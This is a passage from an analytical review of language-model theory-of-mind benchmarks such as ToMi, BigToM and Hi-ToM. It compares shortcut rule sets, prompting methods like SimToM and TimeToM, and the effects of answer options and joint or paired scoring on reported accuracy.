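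ToMi's 75% is much weaker evidence. The two rules in the table answer only the control questions about reality and memory, and Le and colleagues' own rule set already included both. Zhong and colleagues do not give a separate score for the belief questions or explain how the total comes to 75%. If control questions made up half of the sample and the rest were guessed with 50% accuracy, the total would be about 75%; with ToMi's usual two control questions in six, it would be about 66%. The strategy of always naming the current location is better evidence against ToMi, since it gets about 80% on first-order questions, above the 70% bar. But the audit scores each question separately, and ToMi's main defence is joint accuracy.

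BigToM was not one of the eight datasets, and Zhong and colleagues did not score the obvious rule for it. That rule, described in the previous section, picks the new state if the character noticed the change and the old state otherwise.

They consider the flagged datasets acceptable for evaluation but not for training, because training rewards a model for finding the shortcut. In their experiments, training on ExploreToM raised scores on that dataset but lowered them on Hi-ToM. Their results partly support this distinction. On the flagged datasets, the rules scored more than ten points higher than GPT-4o, tested without training, so GPT-4o cannot have been following the rules consistently. A model that sees one story at a time has little opportunity to discover what the stories have in common. The distinction is weaker for a model that was already trained on the dataset or similar ones.

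### A rule set that records who was present

Le and colleagues conceded that a longer set of rules could solve ToMi, and such a set is not hard to write. It would keep a record of the object's location for each character, as the generator does, and update it only when that character is in the room to see where the object is. For second-order questions, it would keep a record for each ordered pair of characters and update it only for events that both were there to see. In the potato story, Carter's record for Abigail still lists the suitcase at the end, because she had left when he moved the potato.

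*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymbolicToM, a system that keeps graphs of where each character believes things are. After each sentence, it works out who witnessed the event and updates only their graphs. To answer a question about where Abigail thinks the potato is, it retrieves the sentences behind her graph and asks a language model simply where the potato is. This raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi by 38 points, to 92%. Language models still made some of the inferences, such as concluding from "Bob then moves the celery to the box" that the celery is in the box, but an explicit algorithm kept track of who knew what.

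Whether such a program has theory of mind, or shows that ToMi can be solved without it, depends on what "has" means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that saying a model "has" theory of mind can mean either that it gives the same answers as people or that it arrives at them by the same computation. A lookup table for multiplication would satisfy the first definition but not the second.

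By the first definition, a program that solves ToMi has the ability, at least in ToMi's small world. The program gets Abigail's belief right because it records what she was in a position to see, which is what the Sally–Anne test is about. Le and colleagues wrote that solving ToMi would demonstrate some ability to reason about false beliefs. The second definition is harder to apply because psychologists disagree about how people work out what others think. People may use something like a theory of how minds cause actions, simulate the other person's decisions, or infer mental states more directly from visible cues.

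Yi and colleagues take the opposite view, that a test solvable by this kind of bookkeeping mostly measures bookkeeping. They had a language model translate each story into actions from a fixed list of seven, such as "move", "open" and "tell". An ordinary program then carried out the actions and recorded the results, and the language model answered the question from that record. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on MMToM-QA and from 42% to 89% on MuMA-ToM, compared with 82.5% and 93.5% for people. Both datasets had passed Zhong and colleagues' audit, so even when a dataset has no one-line shortcut, a longer procedure may handle much of what is needed to answer its questions.

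However, the record includes which objects each character has seen and which remarks they have heard. Working that out is perspective-taking, and if perspective-taking is part of theory of mind, the program has taken over some of the ability itself as well as the preliminaries. On MMToM-QA, the program also helped GPT-4o more with questions about goals than with questions about beliefs. GPT-4o already answered 85% of belief questions correctly without the program and gained only six points with it, while its score on goal questions rose from 43.5% to 86%. The language model still had to infer those goals itself.

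The disagreement resembles a dilemma that the psychologist Michal Kosinski posed about language models. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), we must either accept the tests and grant that the models have theory of mind, or deny that they have it and re-evaluate the tests. Hu and colleagues reject this choice with an example. Some animals and young children who see a red dot on their forehead in a mirror will touch their forehead, which psychologists take as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but this would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for children.

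Likewise, a program that solves ToMi isn't enough to discredit the test. Any procedure that reliably gives the right answers can be written as a program, so that standard would discredit every test. A more useful question is what the program can ignore. Le and colleagues' four rules solve ToM-bAbI while ignoring every name, so ToM-bAbI fails as a test of theory of mind. The Hi-ToM rule uses one name and ignores up to three, so Hi-ToM technically meets their requirement that a test be unsolvable without information about the other agent. For higher-order questions, that requirement should cover every character in the question.

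The program that solves ToMi keeps a record for each of the characters and has to track all of them, but only through ToMi's three kinds of event.

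## Prompting experiments that nearly solve the benchmarks

A program can do the bookkeeping that solves ToMi, but a language model can also do it in plain English if prompted to. Starting in 2023, researchers built several prompting methods on this idea, none of which trains the model on ToMi or BigToM stories.

### SimToM: shorten the story, then ask

In *Think Twice*, Alex Wilf and colleagues introduced the simplest of these methods, SimToM. They based it on simulation theory, the view that people first put themselves in someone else's place and then answer the question from there. SimToM uses a separate prompt for each step:

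1. The model receives the story and lists the events that the character knows about.
2. The model receives only that list, is told that it is the character, and answers the question.

For Abigail in the potato story, the first step should remove Carter's move, which leaves the suitcase as the only container and makes the second step a lookup.

SimToM doesn't make the question "Where does Carter believe Abigail will look?" this easy. It filters the story for the first person named in the question, and Carter was present on the porch for everything that happened to the potato. His version still includes Abigail leaving and the potato being moved, so the model still has to answer an ordinary false-belief question about Abigail.

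Wilf and colleagues tested two small Llama 2 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They took 1,000 questions from a corrected version of ToMi, 100 for each of ten question types: four false-belief types, four true-belief types, memory and reality. They also listed the two containers as answer options, which ToMi itself does not do. From BigToM they took 800 forward-belief and forward-action questions, leaving out backward belief to keep the two datasets alike. These are the results for the larger models, in per cent:

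| | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | ToMi, all | BigToM, false belief | BigToM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 67.25 | 54.25 | 68.6 | 41.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 34.0 | 77.5 | 64.1 | 56.25 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5, SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 25.5 | 90.75 | 66.5 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 74.25 | 61.75 | 74.4 | 93.25 | 95.5 |
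| GPT-4, SimToM | 87.75 | 81.75 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 95.0 |

On ToMi's first-order questions, zero-shot GPT-4 scored 99.5% for true beliefs and 2% for false ones, a wider gap than the table suggests. It almost always named the object's current location. Yet it correctly answered 99% of BigToM's forward-belief questions about false beliefs. BigToM states whether the character noticed the change, whereas in ToMi the reader has to infer what the character saw from who enters and leaves. GPT-4 could evidently answer questions about false beliefs when told what the character had missed.

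Chain of thought raised GPT-4's false-belief score on ToMi by 49 points but lowered its true-belief score by 29. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore a shift from naming the new container to naming the old one. The average of the two scores doesn't reward this shift, because a model that always names the same container gets 50%. GPT-4's average still improved, from 58% zero-shot to 68% with chain of thought and 85% with SimToM. For GPT-3.5 the averages are 61%, 56% and 66%, so SimToM raised its average much less than its false-belief score.

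### The rules inside the prompts

Besides the two steps, Wilf and colleagues' prompts for ToMi include three rules that the stories assume but don't state. Characters know about everything they do. They know about everything that happens in the room they are in, including where objects are and who comes and goes. Once they leave, they no longer know what happens there, unless they return.

The BigToM prompt is even more specific. The model has to check whether the last sentence describes the character noticing the unexpected event. If it does, the model copies out the story unchanged; if not, it keeps only the sentences before the event. These instructions spell out BigToM's shortcut, which is to answer with the new state if the character noticed the event and the old state otherwise. A high score with this prompt shows that a model can follow the rule, but gives little evidence about whether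 it would work out the character's belief without the prompt.

Wilf and colleagues tested whether the ToMi rules explained SimToM's advantage by adding them to GPT-3.5's ordinary prompts, and concluded that the rules made no difference. Overall scores changed little, from 68.6% to 66.8% zero-shot and from 64.1% to 66.6% with chain of thought. But with chain of thought, the false-belief score rose from 34% to 78.75%, close to SimToM's 81%, while the true-belief score fell from 77.5% to 48%.

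When both prompts included the same rules, SimToM beat chain of thought by only two or three points on each kind of belief question. Most of its remaining overall lead came from the memory and reality questions, where it scored 100% and chain of thought with the rules scored 79.5%. The 47-point gain on false beliefs, which Wilf and colleagues call surprising, therefore comes mostly from explaining how ToMi's rooms work. They did not report this control for GPT-4, where SimToM's gain was larger and covered both kinds of belief.

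The rules also make SimToM a less pure example of simulation than its name suggests. The main rival to simulation theory holds that people understand others by applying general knowledge, such as the principle that people see what is in front of them, and SimToM's rules for ToMi are knowledge of that kind. Wilf and colleagues don't take a side on how people understand others.

### Taking SimToM apart

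Wilf and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using GPT-3.5:

| Version | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, all | BigToM, false belief | BigToM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 81.6 |
| Both steps in one prompt | 58.75 | 67.5 | 50.75 | 54.75 |
| Two prompts, with general reasoning as the first step | 31.75 | 46.8 | 37.25 | 58.25 |
| SimToM with worked examples of filtering | 85.5 | 79.3 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
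| Filtering done by people | 96 | 82 | 96 | 98 |

Putting both steps in one prompt lost most of the benefit. Wilf and colleagues report that the model often went back to describing the actual state of the world, as it did with the ordinary prompts. That can't fully explain the BigToM results, because the true-belief score also fell, from 92.75% to 58.75%, and describing the actual state would have been correct on those questions. The model must often have given the old state even though the character had noticed the change.

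The third row shows that a second prompt is not enough by itself. Scores were lower than with ordinary chain of thought when the first step was to reason about the question in general. Two methods that use more computation also didn't help with false beliefs on ToMi. Self-consistency, which generates several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, scored 33.5%. Tree of Thoughts, which explores alternative lines of reasoning and chooses between them, scored 25.75%.

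Three worked examples of filtering ToMi stories raised GPT-3.5's overall ToMi score by 6.5 points. The corresponding BigToM prompt, which breaks the shortcut into separate steps, raised the false-belief score by 20 points. With these prompts, GPT-4 scored 90.7% on ToMi and 95.4% on BigToM, only slightly higher than with plain SimToM.

### When people do the filtering

For the last row of the table, four paid annotators shortened the stories. They had the same instructions as GPT-3.5, could only delete text, and did not see the questions. Wilf and colleagues used 100 questions of each type. With the shortened stories, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly in both datasets. They concluded that models with human-level perspective-taking could nearly solve current theory-of-mind benchmarks.

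On ToMi as a whole, however, the score was only 82%. Wilf and colleagues suggest that this is because true-belief, memory and reality questions don't specifically test perspective-taking. In their appendix, though, GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the memory and reality questions with ordinary SimToM, so those are unlikely to be the cause. They don't explain how they filtered the story for questions that name no character, such as "Where was the potato in the beginning?" Their program takes the third word of each ToMi question as the character's name, which here is "the". The perfect score suggests that the model still had all the information it needed.

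If the memory and reality questions stayed at 100%, the true-belief score *x* follows from the overall average:

(4 × 96 + 4*x* + 2 × 100) / 10 = 82, so *x* = 59.

That is not much better than guessing. With ordinary SimToM, GPT-3.5 scored 64.5% on first-order true-belief questions and 37.5% on second-order ones. Its zero-shot scores on second-order questions were 70.5% for false beliefs and 35% for true ones. Naming the old container two times out of three, regardless of the story, would produce about the same scores. Filtering can't correct this bias when the character saw the move, because the filtered story still includes both containers.

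The experiment shows that deciding what to delete is the hard part of a false-belief question for GPT-3.5. Because the annotators had already removed the event that made the belief false, GPT-3.5 only had to read the shorter story, which doesn't show that it can reason about a false belief.

Deletion also depends on a narrator who reports everything. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a dataset based on everyday writing such as blog posts. In one post, the writer wonders why a romantic interest has not replied to a message. Nothing in the post needs deleting, but the model has to imagine what the other person might be thinking. GPT-3.5 used a passing mention of studying to suggest that schoolwork might have taken priority, which was the key to the right answer. In other cases it made up facts.

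### GPT-4 on BigToM, condition by condition

Gandhi and colleagues had already tested GPT-4 on all of BigToM's question types, including backward belief. They gave credit for a false-belief answer only if the model also got the matching true-belief question right. Like the reality question in the Sally–Anne test, this guards against a model that simply missed the swap. These are the percentages of scenarios in which GPT-4 answered both versions correctly, when the story stated the character's initial belief:

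| | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | One worked example | One worked example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 90 | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Forward action | 90 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Backward belief | 40 | 40 | 49 | 65 |

In 2023, GPT-4 already scored near the maximum on the two forward conditions, even without special prompting. The one clear exception was forward action when the story didn't state the initial belief, where it answered both versions correctly in 79% of scenarios zero-shot and in 98% after seeing one example.

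Gandhi and colleagues consider it fair to include a worked example in the prompt, because their human participants also received one. They are more cautious about examples that spell out the reasoning, which the participants did not get. They think copying the reasoning template is enough to solve most of BigToM, so a higher score need not mean better theory of mind. They make the same objection to an earlier study by Moghaddam and Honey, in which one example with reasoning led to a perfect score on a set of false-belief stories that all required much the same steps.

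Adding an example without reasoning to the prompt raised GPT-4's false-belief score on backward-belief questions from 77% to 92% but lowered its true-belief score from 62% to 57%. The example was a forward-belief question about a false belief, where the right answer is the old state, so GPT-4 may have become more inclined to choose the old state rather than better at inferring beliefs.

The scores also reveal how GPT-4 failed. With one example, it got 57% of the true-belief versions right, 92% of the false-belief versions, and both in 49% of scenarios. The share in which it got both wrong is then

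1 − 0.57 − 0.92 + 0.49 = 0.

In the remaining 51% of scenarios, GPT-4 got exactly one version right. The two versions have opposite answers, so it must have given the same answer about the character's belief in both, regardless of what the character did (in Noor's case, going back to the fridge or making the latte).

SimToM's filtering can't help here because the story doesn't say whether Noor saw the swap, so her belief has to be inferred from what she does next. Other methods are designed for this kind of inference. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) have the model write four hypotheses about what a character is thinking and update them as the story goes on. After each action, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, and hypotheses that make it unlikely lose weight. For example, if Noor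 goes to the fridge, the hypothesis that she thinks the pitcher contains oat milk should lose weight.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2025) explicitly uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's probability estimates. It also selects which beliefs, goals and earlier events to consider, and adds more if the answer is still too uncertain. Like the previous approach, it does not reduce the question to a lookup.

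### Second-order questions and TimeToM

SimToM leaves some second-order questions unsolved, as in the potato story. With SimToM, GPT-4 averaged 94% on ToMi's first-order questions but only 76% on second-order ones.

*TimeToM*, by Guiyang Hou and colleagues, addresses this by having the model give each sentence a time and list the times at which each character was aware of what was happening. For a first-order question, the model answers from the list of the character the question is about. For a second-order question, a tool finds the times on both characters' lists, and the question becomes where the object was during those times.

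In the potato story, Carter is aware of lines 2 to 5 and line 7, and Abigail is aware of lines 3 to 6 and line 8. Both lists include lines 3, 4 and 5, during which the potato is in the suitcase. The suitcase is the right answer to where Carter thinks Abigail will look. In effect, TimeToM keeps the same record for pairs of characters as a rule set for ToMi would need to keep, but a language model fills in much of it.

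The overlap is the same in both directions, so the tool must also give the same answer when the question is where Abigail thinks Carter will look. That works in the potato story. But suppose Abigail came back and found the potato in the envelope, knowing that only Carter had been on the porch. She might well conclude that he had moved it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the overlap alone.

With TimeToM, GPT-4 scored 96.0% on the same ToMi questions as SimToM, including 98.75% on false-belief questions and 94.5% on second-order questions. Most of the second-order gain came from the tool. GPT-4 scored 79% with the lists alone, 96% when it used the tool's version of the question directly, and 95% when it used that version to revise its first answer. TimeToM made little difference on BigToM's forward-belief questions (97.0%, against 97.5% zero-shot).

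SymbolicToM, the belief-graph system of Sclar and colleagues, handles second-order questions by keeping a graph for each chain of characters, such as one for what Carter thinks Abigail believes. The number of chains grows quickly and can reach 205 (5 + 20 + 60 + 120) with five characters and questions up to the fourth order. ToMi's stories have few characters, so the number stays manageable.

### A comparison on newer models

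If filtering is what models lack, SimToM should help newer models too, unless they already do the filtering themselves. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *EnigmaToM*, compared the methods on seven models, using five samples of 100 ToMi stories each. The results for the three largest models, in per cent, were:

| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 |
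| Chain of thought | 76.9 | 76.7 | 74.1 |
| SimToM | 74.9 | 74.9 | 71.2 |
| TimeToM | 72.3 | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| EnigmaToM, prompted version | 84.7 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

SimToM did worse than a plain prompt on six of the seven models. The difference for GPT-4o is small enough that it could be due to chance, since the model's scores varied by two to four points between samples. But GPT-4o showed nothing like the 21-point gain that Wilf and colleagues found for GPT-4.

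GPT-4o scored 76.7% without help, ten points more than GPT-4 in the earlier experiment, so SimToM had less room to improve its score. The two teams also used different versions of ToMi and different answer formats, and Wilf and colleagues balanced their question types. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 did much better on true-belief questions than on false-belief ones, so a sample with fewer false-belief questions would make SimToM look less useful. These differences make it hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to the models.

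TimeToM had raised GPT-4's score to 96%, but when Xu and colleagues tested it, it lowered GPT-4o's score to 72.3% and raised Qwen2.5 72B's by 15 points. They had to rebuild the method from its published prompts because the code was not available, so they may have missed something important. Still, a method whose results depend this much on the model or the details of the set-up is weak evidence of a general ability.

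EnigmaToM filters events with a more structured system. A language model identifies where each character is after each event, and the system uses this to hide the events that a character missed. For a question about what Carter thinks Abigail believes, it applies Carter's filter and then Abigail's. Without this filtering, GPT-4o's score fell from 84.7% to 67.4%, lower than with a plain prompt. Removing the other part of the method, which adds details about objects to the story, had a much smaller effect on ToMi, where GPT-4o still scored 81.1%.

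Wilf and colleagues were probably right that filtering is the main difficulty in ToMi, but their two prompts don't reliably get a model to do it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which used versions of SimToM and SymbolicToM as baselines, also found that their relative effectiveness varied between models.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

Yi and colleagues left both datasets out of their experiments because they considered older, template-based tests nearly saturated with chain of thought alone. They cite *EnigmaToM* and the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues on weighted hypotheses as support.

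There is good evidence that BigToM is nearly solved. Kim and colleagues report 98.0% for GPT-4o, both with and without chain of thought, on the 249 items that remained after human annotators checked the data. Yi and colleagues, however, attribute a GPT-4o score of 82.42% to the same paper. They also attribute a Gemini 2.0 score to it, but the only Gemini model in its main results is the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

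Neither paper shows that ToMi is saturated. The seven models Xu and colleagues tested scored between 53.7% and 76.9% with chain of thought. Kim and colleagues used a reworded version of ToMi, on which GPT-4o scored 67.0% with chain of thought. Wrong labels in ToMi can't easily explain scores this low, since GPT-4 with TimeToM matched the answer key on 96% of questions in a similar version.

Newer models do not necessarily score higher on these benchmarks. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan et al., October 2026) tested twelve models on nine benchmarks, including 1,200 multiple-choice questions from BigToM and 254 from ToMi. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 86.9% on BigToM and 72.4% on ToMi. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored slightly lower, at 85.1% and 70.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84.5% and 59.1%.

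GPT-3.5 probably does not reason better about stories than a model released three years later. With a sample of 254 questions, differences of one or two points could be due to chance, and ToMi results depend heavily on how much a model reasons before it answers, as GPT-4's scores showed. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. The scores are therefore better evidence of how these models perform under one set-up than of the best that current models can do.

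The BigToM score also covers a different mix of questions from the earlier experiments. The 1,200 questions work out to 24 conditions for each of 50 scenarios, so half should be controls in which nothing relevant changes. If GPT-5.6-Luna answered all the controls correctly, it got about 70% of the other questions right. A third of those other questions are about backward belief, which the SimToM and TimeToM tests left out. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged about 86% zero-shot on the same twelve non-control conditions.

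The main results, in per cent, are hard to compare directly because of these differences:

| Source | Model and prompt | ToMi | BigToM | BigToM questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Think Twice* | GPT-4, SimToM | 87.8 | 95.0 | Forward belief and forward action |
| *TimeToM* | GPT-4, TimeToM | 96.0 | 97.0 | Forward belief |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, chain of thought | 76.9 | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, chain of thought | – | 98.0 | 249 checked items |
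| Chung and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna, choice of listed answers | 70.9 | 85.1 | 24 conditions, half of them controls |

BigToM's forward questions have been saturated since GPT-4. Its backward-belief questions were far from saturated when Gandhi and colleagues tested them, and the later averages don't show whether that has changed.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is about 0.91 for the five best ToMi scores in Chung and colleagues' comparison, which counts as high saturation, but only 0.71 for BigToM. The five ToMi scores lie between 67% and 72%, and the index is high partly because 254 questions are too few to tell them apart. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation because the scores are so far from the ceiling.

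## How answer options and scoring rules move the score

GPT-4o's published scores on ToMi range from 62% to 77%. Some of that spread arises because papers differ in whether they show the model the possible answers, how a program recognises a correct reply, and whether a question earns credit by itself or only if related questions are also answered correctly.

### ToMi's missing answer options

ToMi supplies a story, a question and a label, but no answer options. The networks of 2019 didn't need them, because Le and colleagues trained them on ToMi stories, from which they could learn that the answer is always a container. A language model without that training is asked only "Where will Charlotte look for the melon?", so it could sensibly name a room. *Think Twice*, the paper that introduced SimToM, reports a model answering "front yard" when both containers were in the front yard. That answer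 is true, but it is marked wrong because it doesn't identify which container Charlotte has in mind.

The corrected version of ToMi that Wilf and colleagues used may have made this error more likely. After each sentence locating the object, it adds one locating the container, such as "The basket is in the front yard." In the original potato story, the porch is mentioned only when people enter or leave it. The added sentence removes one ambiguity but also gives the model another possible answer to a "where" question.

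Wilf and colleagues used a program to extract the two containers from each story and list them as options with the question. This excludes "front yard" as an answer, but it also raises the score from guessing to 50%. The model no longer has to find the relevant places in the story or decide how precise its answer should be.

Models can still score below 50%, because they can decline to choose. The Llama 2 models often did, and their prompts had to include an instruction not to reply that there was not enough information. With chain of thought, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 16.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions and 63.5% on the true-belief ones. These scores add up to 80, while those of a model that always picked a container but ignored who saw what would add up to about 100. Refusals may account for part of the shortfall.

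In their chain-of-thought prompt for BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues also told chat models to always pick an option. This is reasonable when the story settles the answer. But in a backward-belief question, the story leaves open whether Noor noticed the swap, so "not enough information" is a defensible reply, and the format doesn't allow it.

BigToM's action questions would be hard to score without answer options. In one story, a hiker named Rashid has not noticed the fog rolling in, and the question is "What will Rashid do?" The options are that he hikes on confidently or that he considers waiting. Without them, a model could answer that he stops for a drink, and no program could mark that against the key. Removing the options from the belief questions would change little, because those questions already name both possible states ("oat milk or almond milk?").

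### One model, several scores

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o on ToMi as a baseline for models that they trained themselves. Their set-up differs from that of Xu and colleagues in almost every respect:

| | Lu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's score | 62.0% | 76.7% plain, 76.9% with chain of thought |
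| Version of ToMi | Apparently the original wording | Disambiguated |
| Prompt | Chain of thought | Plain or chain of thought |
| Options | None | Two possible answers |
| Finding the answer | Pattern matching on the reply | Model puts its answer between markers |
| Questions | 5,994 | Five samples, about 114 each |

(The ToMi story that Lu and colleagues print has no sentence placing a container in a room, which is why their version looks like the original.)

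The 15-point gap could come from the wording of the stories, the answer options, the matching rule or possibly the mix of questions. All of these changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Chain of thought can't explain the gap, since both teams tried it and it made almost no difference in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Chance can't explain it either, because Xu and colleagues' chain-of-thought scores varied by only about three points between samples and Lu and colleagues used thousands of questions. Wilf and colleagues say that leaving out the options artificially lowers scores, but they give no scores without options to show by how much.

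Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4o at 77.0%, close to Xu and colleagues' figure, and Kim and colleagues' 67.0% is for a reworded version of ToMi, so these two further results don't settle the matter.

A comparison within one paper avoids most of these problems, but it can still give strange results. In Lu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini scored 70.6%, almost nine points above the larger GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than GPT-4o-mini is thought to be, scored 57.2%, only three points more than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 5,994 questions, a nine-point difference isn't noise. All these models answered the same questions under the same matching rule, so the format can't be the whole explanation, but it may not have affected them equally. If GPT-4o more often named the room, or used phrasing that the rule didn't recognize, it would have lost marks for style. It might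 also just have been worse at these questions. Counting the replies that named neither container would help distinguish these explanations.

### Removing the options from Hi-ToM

The cleaner experiment is to give a model the same questions with and without answer options. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* using Hi-ToM, which has questions up to the fourth order. They chose Hi-ToM because its answers are containers named in the story, so replies are easy to mark without a list of options.

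The researchers were trying to explain why five reasoning models had not consistently outperformed four non-reasoning ones on three benchmarks. Within each model family, the reasoning models always scored higher on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and always scored lower on ToMATO, which consists of conversations. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.7% against GPT-4o's 60.7%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% against 69.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

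The ordinary "non-reasoning" models seem to have used chain of thought for part of the main comparison, though. In a separate experiment, chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3's Hi-ToM score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. Their scores in the main comparison, 69.4% and 58.6%, are exactly halfway between the scores with and without chain of thought, which suggests they are averages of the two.

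Removing the options changed the picture considerably (accuracy in per cent):

| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched on | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched off | 55.7 | 51.0 |

The two Qwen3-8B rows show the same model with reasoning switched on and off. On the same stories testing higher-order beliefs, reasoning lowered its score by nearly eight points when the model was given answer options and raised it by twelve points when it wasn't.

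Gong and colleagues explain this as option matching. In the reasoning they print, the model jumps between the answer options looking for a justification for each, but follows the story in order when it has no options. They think the non-reasoning model relied on the options for cues and lost those cues when the options were removed.

The limit on output length is another possible explanation, which they don't discuss. Wherever a model allowed it, they limited its output to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at that length, so many of them may be replies that the limit cut off before the model reached an answer. A model that doesn't have to work through a long list of options might finish within the limit.

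One result from Gong and colleagues fits this reading. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6% with the options, more than it scored when the options were removed. They take this as evidence that long deliberation is harmful in itself. They also raised scores on Hi-ToM by showing models the options only after they had reasoned. But that method also cuts the reasoning short at the third "wait", so it doesn't separate the two explanations. Keeping the options and raising the output limit would. Until someone does that, the 14-point gains are good evidence that the format matters but weaker evidence about why.

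Answer options narrow the choice in ToMi, which gives two, but in Hi-ToM, which gives fifteen, they mostly add names to consider. In one Hi-ToM item that Gong and colleagues print, a green pepper moves between a suitcase, a bottle and a pantry, and the other twelve containers listed as options don't appear in the story. This difference may be why GPT-4o scored lower with options on Hi-ToM but higher with them on ToMi. Using chain of thought, it scored 69.0% on Hi-ToM without options in Lu and colleagues' test and 52.7% with multiple choice in Xu and colleagues'. On ToMi, Xu and colleagues' format gave the higher score. The two papers differ in other ways too, but adding options clearly doesn't change scores by a fixed number of points.

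### Joint accuracy

Once a program has decided which answers are right, the scoring rule determines what they are worth. Le and colleagues define joint accuracy over a set of stories *S* as

Acc_J(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} Π_{q∈Q_s} 1(â_q = a_q),

where Q_s is the set of questions about story *s*, a_q is the label and â_q is the model's answer. The indicator 1(·) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake makes the product for that story 0.

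The best network of 2019, the recurrent entity network, averaged 90.6% over all questions but had a joint accuracy of 66.8%. An average of 90.6% means 0.094 × 6 ≈ 0.56 wrong answers per story. What that does to joint accuracy depends on how the mistakes are distributed:

| Distribution of the mistakes | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never more than one per story | 43.6% |
| Independent of one another (0.906⁶) | 55.3% |
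| Actual result | 66.8% |
| All six wrong whenever any is wrong | 90.6% |

The network answered every reality and memory question correctly, but only 55% of first-order and 37% of second-order false-belief questions, so its mistakes clustered to some extent. The control questions raised its average, but the stories in which it got a belief wrong still counted as failures.

Joint accuracy can also change how systems rank. Le and colleagues' four rules averaged 77.5% and the memory network averaged 77.2%, but the memory network had higher joint accuracy, 44.3% against 36.5%, because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer stories.

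The rule also nearly eliminates credit for guessing between two options. Someone who flips a coin for each question averages 50% on individual questions but gets all six right in only one story out of 64, or 1.6%.

Later papers mostly dropped Le and colleagues' joint accuracy, which counts a story as correct only if every question about it is answered correctly. Wilf and colleagues drew separate random samples of each question type, and Xu and colleagues used little more than one question per story, so neither could have calculated it. Lu and colleagues used 5,994 questions, enough for six on each of 999 stories, but they report the share of questions answered correctly. Their 62.0% for GPT-4o should therefore be compared with the 90.6% of questions that the entity network answered correctly after training on ToMi, not with the network's joint accuracy of 66.8%.

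Joint accuracy also has drawbacks. A single wrong label fails a reader who gets all six answers right. Identifying which question caused a low score requires the scores by question type, which Le and colleagues also report.

### BigToM's paired scoring

BigToM's rule that a false-belief answer counts only if the true-belief twin is also right is a smaller version of the same safeguard.

Suppose a test has four pairs of stories about a potato that someone moves from a suitcase to an envelope. In one story of each pair, Abigail doesn't see the move and will look in the suitcase. In the other she does see it and will look in the envelope. Four ways of answering would score as follows:

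| Way of answering | False-belief items | True-belief items | Average | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "suitcase" (outdated location) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 4 |
| Always "envelope" (current location) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 4 |
| Coin flip, on average | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 of 4 |
| According to what Abigail saw | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 4 |

On the false-belief items alone, always answering "suitcase" scores the same as working out what Abigail knows. Under paired scoring, it scores lower than random guessing.

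Real models came close to doing this. These are zero-shot results from 2023 for forward-belief questions in which the story states the character's initial belief, in per cent:

| | False belief alone | True belief alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 72 | 43 | 41 |
| text-davinci-003 | 98 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95 | 35 | 31 |
| Claude 1.3 | 97 | 62 | 59 |
| Claude 2 | 94 | 55 | 52 |
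| GPT-4 | 99 | 91 | 90 |

Five of the six models had nearly solved the task in 2023 according to the first column, where their scores hardly differ, but their scores in the last column range from 25% to 90%.

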